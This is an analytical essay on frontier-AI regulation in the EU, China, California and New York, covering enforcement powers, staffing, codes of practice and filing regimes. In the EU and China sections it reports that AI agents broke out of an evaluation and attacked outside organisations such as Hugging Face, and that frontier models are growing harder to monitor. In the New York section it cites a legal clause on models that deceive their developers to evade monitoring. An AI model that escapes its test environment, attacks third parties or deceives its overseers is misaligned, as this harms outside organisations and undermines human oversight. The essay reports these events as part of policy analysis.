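The European Union passed a law on frontier models before it had the staff to apply it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, take a model off the European market and fine the company. The AI Office, which does this work within the Commission, reportedly had 36 people in its evaluation unit when those powers began.

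### A late addition to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. The proposal banned a few practices and put the heaviest duties on uses the Commission considered high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no obvious place for a model that could write poems, computer code and legal letters. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) traces the decision to cover the underlying models to the launch of ChatGPT, though national governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before then.

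The European Parliament added duties for such models to its version in June 2023. That November, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The December compromise set two levels of duty.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its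 developer from these extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The drafters expected the technology to change and let the Commission adjust that figure without a new law.

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before Parliament held its final vote on the Act. The Office has no separate legal existence. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, it is a "function" of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. This spared the Commission from founding a new agency. It also leaves the decision to fine a developer with the commissioners, who are politicians.

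### What the Commission can demand

The mildest power is to request information. *Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents it has to keep and for anything else needed to check compliance. Each request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. The developer's lawyers may answer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

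The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents leave doubts, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, whose members represent the EU's governments. *Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, allows the Commission to demand access to the model through an API, the connection other companies' software uses to reach it, or by other technical means, including source code. Britain's institute has to ask for this kind of access, and developers can refuse. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

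*Article 93* of the European Commission's text then lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Despite the mild wording, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding and close the case.

Under that article, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This condition matters a great deal to a small office, because the Commission cannot use the power without evaluators. The article sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, requiring only that the step be necessary and appropriate, but a court would presumably want evidence for that too.

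The Commission can back all these powers with fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show intent or negligence. It can fine a company for refusing to provide information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure, even if the model is harmless.

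Some press reports mistakenly give the maximum fine as 7%, which is the ceiling (or €35 million if higher) for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Article 101 also sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph (2026) gives one of 1% in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. According to Mondaq, the 1% figure applies to companies that give false information about AI systems to national authorities or certification bodies.

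Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Younger developers face lower maximum fines. The cap is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind OpenAI's growth, with sales doubling. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and its actual revenue for that year must have been lower, so a fine imposed in 2026 could hardly exceed $600 million.

The procedure is also slow. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. A developer a week from a launch would have little reason to expect a decision before then.

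### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but most of the detail on how to do so is in the Code of Practice. The AI Office opened the drafting of the Code to companies, academics and campaign groups in September 2024, and nearly a thousand people took part. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts.

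The drafters published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to document how it will assess and manage risks, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

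Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the Act some other way. But the Commission has to take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine, and it warns in its guidelines that companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information, Christoph writes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code went well beyond the Act.

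Campaigners had the opposite complaint. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could do little in meetings except vote on which questions the chairs should answer. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that successive drafts made assessing some risks to fundamental rights optional. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, though a signatory must still consider whether its model poses other systemic risks.

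Complaints from both sides don't show that the drafters found the right balance. The text is better evidence of industry influence, because it lets each signatory decide how much risk to accept. British MPs found the same weakness in Britain's voluntary system. Lobbying may explain the weakness in the EU text, but so may the state of the science, since in 2025 there was no agreed measure of how dangerous a model may be. The workshops also had a practical justification, because the developers knew most about how to test their own models. The Atomic Energy Commission's experts likewise knew most about reactors, but critics still attacked the commission.

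Peltzman's theory of rules that favour large firms does not fit the Code very well. The chapter that costs the most to comply with applies to a handful of very rich companies, and small developers can usually ignore it.

### Thirty-six evaluators and some outside help

When the Commission presented the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff across all of the Office's work, including promoting AI in industry and supporting research. The evaluation unit, the part that matters most for frontier models, had 36 people in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

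Britain's institute says it has over 100 technical staff. The comparison is rough, because a Commission unit's staff may also include lawyers and administrators, which would make the gap in technical staff wider. The British institute also has no supervisory duties, so its staff can spend their time on research and tests. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

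Besides money, another difficulty is that few people can evaluate a frontier model, and Bertuzzi points out that public authorities compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world. The 2024 plan also included a lead scientific adviser. The Commission named Alessandro Abate of Oxford University to the post about two years later, in time for the start of enforcement.

The Commission has tried to get the expertise it lacks from outside. Its main source is the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer and can send the AI Office a formal alert that justifies an evaluation. The 60 experts will add less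 capacity to the 36 staff than their number suggests, because they have other jobs and most will advise the Office rather than spend weeks on testing.

The pool is small enough for the same people to serve in more than one role. Bengio helped to write the Code and now sits on the panel that advises on its enforcement, as Punto Informatico notes. He has no stake in a frontier developer's sales, so this is hardly regulatory capture, but he will sometimes judge how well his own rules work.

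The AI Office also hires private firms. The European Commission has sought bids for technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract covers only the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can start sooner than civil servants the Commission has yet to recruit. But they may also work for AI developers, and the Office still needs staff who can judge whether a contractor's tests are sound.

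Insiders may be among the Office's least expensive sources of help. The Office runs a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies are well placed to notice when a model does not match its documentation, but they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they cannot easily replace.

### More work from the Omnibus

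The Office's job grew on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force six days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. Most coverage focused on the law's postponement of the duties on high-risk uses, which now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The law did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of some products, in addition to models. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's current text, the Office alone oversees AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, with some exceptions. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore has to check whether many of Europe's most popular chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine. That rule took effect on the same day as the Office's powers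 over models.

The Office gained a further duty on 2 December, when the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Office shares enforcement with national authorities and that the 7% ceiling does apply here. Few politicians would accept a delay in enforcing this ban while the Office studies frontier models. In August, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already urged the Office not to waste its limited capacity on what he called "niche concerns".

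The Omnibus also lets the Office inspect a company's premises and interview people there when it investigates products that it alone supervises, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power over models, so the Office could visit a developer to investigate its chatbot but would have to make its inquiries about the underlying model in writing.

### The first requests

On 31 July, two days before it gained the power to compel answers, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Formal requests to developers followed in August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents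 developers under the Act, he describes the document, and 29 August was a Saturday. Both dates could also be right if the Office sent the requests in batches.

The document was titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request under EU competition law, and under the AI Act when the request is about an AI product. But Article 91 of the Act requires providers to answer requests about models.

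The Office sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq says these companies had neither published the required summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the Office. The other went to a smaller group of leading developers and covered security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview in Euractiv, says the Office asked how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release.

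These were sensible first questions for an office with few evaluators, because the developers had to do most of the work. If a company's later conduct contradicts its answer, the Commission can fine it for the false answer without proving that the model was dangerous.

In October the press identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Office's requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). These were probably not new requests, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, listed the same subjects in October as in August, and in November she spoke of only one earlier round.

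The first requests known to deal specifically with the incidents went to both companies on 6 November, sixteen weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it. According to a Commission spokesperson, whose account appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

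Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests more than two months after sending them.

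By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. Virkkunen said information requests always come first and formal investigations were possible. An open letter from several think tanks and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the whole sequence of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

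The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover what happens in a developer's tests.

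A Commission official described that exemption more narrowly to Punto Informatico. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, the official said, but the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Both positions have weaknesses. The exemption depends on whether a company has put a model on the market, and developers often keep testing a model after its release. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was its flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the company would struggle to describe the model as a prototype. The argument for exemption is stronger for a model that no customer has used.

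The official's reading makes some sense, because an exemption for laboratory work loses its point once the work has damaged someone else's computers. But the definition concerns when a company sells a model and does not mention where the model's effects occur, and a court may hold the Commission to that wording. OpenAI could add that the Commission had no power to fine anyone at the time of the attack, although the underlying duties had applied for almost a year.

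Even if the Commission wins, the Office would gain authority over a test only after the test had gone wrong. It could punish a developer for a badly sealed test environment but could not inspect the environment before a model broke out. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and in its first requests the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer that already sells a related model has good reason to answer, but a new company that has never released anything might not have to.

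Askland warned about this kind of error, a rule that describes a technology as it was at one moment. In 2023 the drafters reasonably assumed that a model could do little harm to outsiders before anyone sold it. After the summer of 2026, British MPs asked for powers that apply during development.

### Law before capacity

Under the law, the Commission has received information that the British and American governments cannot demand from developers in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic had to report their incidents to it, and they must answer its follow-up questions truthfully or risk a fine. In early December, British ministers could require neither incident reports nor truthful answers.

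The Commission lacks its own knowledge of how models behave. Britain's institute could say how often Astra attacked targets outside its task because its staff had measured it. The AI Office has published nothing comparable and depends heavily on what developers declare. The open letter asked for staff and tools to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company has used. In Brussels too, access to models has so far depended on developers' goodwill. Before the powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission its newest model and Anthropic did not, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Commission can now insist on access to any model on the European market, but an evaluation would occupy much of its small unit.

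The staff shortage also affects which risks get attention. In August, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against "headline-driven" enforcement that deals only with cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office's first security questions focused on closely related subjects, and with 36 people it had little choice. But discrimination by a widely used model may do a great deal of harm without attracting press coverage.

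The possible US reaction is another reason for caution. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commerce, as it had with the EU's other digital laws. The Commission would want a very well-documented case before it fined an American developer, and it would need evaluators to build one.

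The US Federal Radio Commission, created in 1927, also had strong powers before it had engineers, and it had to reassign nearly every station within months. The AI Office has been luckier because nobody needs its permission to release a model. Its lack of staff has delayed enforcement, but has not stopped the industry or forced the Office into hasty decisions that it could not undo.

Getting legal powers before staff has probably made the EU better than Britain at finding out what companies did, but worse at finding out what their models can do, though four months of enforcement is limited evidence. The EU's shortage of evaluators looks easier to fix than Britain's lack of legal powers. The Commission can hire evaluators with its next budget, or pay contractors in the meantime. A British government that wants the Commission's powers needs an act of Parliament, and Labour has yet to introduce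 a bill. In the EU, slow lawmaking now helps keep the existing law in place, because anyone who wants weaker rules for frontier models has to persuade the member states and the European Parliament to change it.

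## China: giving the task to an existing regulator

China assigned the regulation of generative AI to an existing agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC had policed the Chinese internet for years and kept a register of the algorithms that recommend videos and news. It could therefore delay a chatbot's launch in the summer of 2023, three years before the European Commission could fine a developer. But the CAC kept its old priorities, and it looks mainly at what a chatbot says and what data it was trained on.

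### How the CAC got the job

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, traces the register to March 2022. A company whose recommendation system could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to assess the system's security and file a description of it within ten working days of launch. Later that year, rules on AI-generated images, voices and text imposed the same duties.

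The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the main risk the CAC foresaw was that people would use the technology to manipulate public opinion and stir up collective action. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The agencies did not need a legislative vote because they relied on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to open their services to the public.

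### What the agencies dropped from the draft

The agencies softened the rules considerably in those three months. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", but the agencies deleted the phrase after criticism, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* lists other requirements they dropped, including a ban on profiling users, checks on users' real names, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it from repeating illegal content.

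Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the draft and final versions. The draft required developers to ensure that their training data was authentic and accurate, while the final text requires "effective measures" to improve the data. The final text also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, added articles promoting innovation and Chinese-made technology, and exempted companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Sun and Zeng think that comments from companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry, influenced the changes.

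Some of these changes were realistic, since no developer can guarantee that billions of web pages are true. Losing the fines mattered less than it seems, because the largest was about $14,000 and the agencies can still punish violations under the cybersecurity and data laws, which allow much bigger penalties. For frontier models, the exemption matters more, because it leaves a developer's private testing outside the Measures. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped from an evaluation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might have broken other laws, but the Measures would not have required it to file anything beforehand.

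### How a filing works

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. It starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which lawyers describe as largely a formality. It then makes a much harder "large model" filing, which the CAC introduced with little published explanation. The company sends the CAC's provincial office its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and a report on its own security assessment. It also gives officials accounts so they can try the chatbot before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

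Bit Wise reconstructed this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another. Some said that provincial offices ran the tests, others said that these offices only forwarded papers to Beijing, and some had heard that the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing. Practice may differ by province and may have changed since then.

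The test questions now follow a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing system. A developer must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and update them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks.

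Two smaller sets, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set, which it should not answer, and no more than 5% of the second, which it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a general chatbot cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

In its compliance guide, Tech Jack Solutions estimates that the large-model filing takes three to six months, including a provincial review and then a national one. This is a rough commercial estimate, but even three months is nearly twice as long as the typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Companies that build on a model someone else has already filed can instead register with the local office, a process that Tech Jack Solutions says takes two to three months.

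Scholars disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who stresses that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that officials created a licence in practice by not accepting a filing until the model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. No company formally fails, because it can always revise its model and try again. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies give up.

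By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications locally, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filed services had numbered 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures count services, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes, so they do not show how many models or companies China has.

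In September and October the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing. Developers must have updated far more chatbots than that, so most updates seem either to go without a new national review or to count as new filings. Under the standard, developers are to repeat the safety assessment themselves after an important update.

### Mostly words and data

Of the 31 risks reviewers look for, eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the others concern commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or personal rights, such as privacy. Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

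None of the 31 deals specifically with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a bomb might fall under terrorism or danger to health, but the test would only show whether the chatbot answers it. Britain's institute also tries to find out what a model can do once someone has defeated its safeguards. The 90% pass mark would make little sense for these risks, since a model that gave useful help with one bioweapons question in ten would be dangerous.

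The filing also applies to services, and the Interim Measures do not mention publishing a model's weights, so the CAC's power over DeepSeek's chatbot does not extend to the models DeepSeek offers for download.

Chinese officials recognise severe risks in their plans and guidance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee and the government's computer emergency team published the more detailed AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons as well as loss of human control, and the update made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

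But the framework is not binding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, and they recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. The CAC already has access to public chatbots before launch, so it could add such tests to the filing. It would need staff who could run them and a version of the model without its safeguards.

### The safety association and its partners

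The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest Chinese counterpart to Britain's institute. Its members, which include universities, laboratories and state research institutes, presented it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It cannot give developers orders and, unlike the British institute, is not known to have tested models before release.

The association's clearest contribution so far has been to convene a session in July 2025 at which Chinese companies updated their voluntary commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024 to assess their models before releasing them, and five more signed at the July session. Under the new version, signatories are meant to look harder at misuse in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it has not published the results,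 so the public cannot tell what the promise achieved.

The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a more demanding but voluntary framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines", at which it may have to stop development or release.

China's safety researchers also work with foreign colleagues. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who chairs the EU's scientific panel. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and a state research institute. China therefore has researchers who study severe risks, though they work mostly outside the filing system.

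### The July 2026 rules on human-like services

The CAC's next major rules on generative AI took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that two of the largest companies were withdrawing products before the rules took effect. The CAC completed filings for 133 services in September and October, one of which offered human-like interaction.

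An existing regulator can evidently move fast on a new product, since less than seven months passed between draft and enforcement. The same month, the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree.

A general AI law has taken much longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but not in its 2025 plan. Merits & Tree reports that the national planning commission promised in July 2026 to speed up work on the law. Concern for Chinese developers probably contributed to the delay, though the government has not said so. The CAC's quick rules also made a law less urgent.

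### A powerful regulator with little independence

The CAC also promotes the industry it regulates. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, said in 2024 that generative AI was "forcefully driving economic and societal growth" (Jiang, *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth*). That August he promised to simplify filing and cut companies' costs. The next year the CAC worked with the National Development and Reform Commission on the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which encourage government offices to use AI. Local governments also have reasons to want filings to succeed. The Beijing government publicized the city's 30% share of the country's filed models in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

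Developers also helped to write the test they have to pass. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business are listed among the organisations that drafted the standard, alongside universities and a police research institute. The companies' engineers knew what a model could achieve, but they also had an interest in a test their own products would pass.

Even so, the CAC can punish a large company severely. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing service, days after the company listed its shares in New York, and a year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan. Chinese chatbot developers would also struggle to argue that delays at home will lose them domestic users to foreign competitors, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and the Interim Measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Competition abroad is a better argument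 for leniency, but a company can launch there while it waits for approval in China.

The CAC has almost no independence from politicians. It is also the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, and its website carries both names. The Interim Measures let officials inspect services, demand explanations of training data and algorithms, and suspend a provider that refuses to correct a violation. The measures do not protect the CAC's director from dismissal or require officials to publish test results. If reviewers found a serious danger in a model that Party leaders wanted to promote, the public might never hear of it.

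There is little evidence about the CAC's staff. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the thorough review for riskier models. The monthly total has risen since then, which could mean that the CAC has more reviewers, that its checks are lighter or that companies are better prepared.

Public support is even harder to judge. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026), but that shows demand for the products and is little evidence of support for the regulator. Parents may well welcome limits on AI companions. The CAC controls what people can say online about the government, so a lack of public complaints is poor evidence that people approve of the CAC's work.

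## New York and California: state oversight under federal pressure

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created the first American regulator for frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later sends developers' reports to existing state offices. New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator, and the office's powers begin on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

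### The regulator California did not create

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and later versions covered only those that also cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

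The early text would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology. Developers would have certified every year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. The division would have reviewed the certificates, published summaries of its findings, written guidance and charged fees to cover its costs.

Legislators first put a five-member board above the division, then in August removed the division. The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, with seats for the AI industry, open-source developers and specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. The agency would have updated the definition of a covered model each year and written guidance on preventing harm, both subject to the board's approval.

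Anthropic had asked for several of the August changes, including the removal of the division. The changes also removed the perjury clause and most of the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before they caused harm. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Anthropic's role in removing its own future regulator looks like an example of Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation for their own benefit. But the company also had a respectable argument, close to Collingridge's, that a new agency would write detailed rules before anyone knew which safety practices worked.

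In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

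The first objection was reasonable because training cost is only a rough guide to danger, though the agency could have adjusted the definition. The second applies better to software that screens job applicants than to the harms Wiener had in mind, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever its owner meant people to use it. Newsom also noted in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an economic reason for caution.

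### Reports to the earthquake office

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, also by Wiener, followed that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger.

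The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares California for earthquakes and wildfires. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions. None of these offices can demand to test a model or stop its release.

This arrangement was quick and cheap, since developers had legal duties three months after the signature and California had no agency to staff. But the state also has no office whose main job is to judge whether a framework is good. In September 2026 Newsom tried to partly make up for this by ordering officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

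### What New York cut

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, as New York governors often do. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes copied much of California's SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

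The table compares the two versions. Its description of the first is based partly on Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and its description of the second is based on the text published by the New York State Senate.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
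| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

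The ban on releasing a dangerous model was the biggest loss. Without it, New York can punish a developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own framework, but not for releasing a risky model when the developer discloses the risk and its framework allows the release. Punishing developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

The move to a revenue threshold helps a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The laboratory still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the Act's main penalty clause applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

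The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The June bill covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The final definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, with one exception. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

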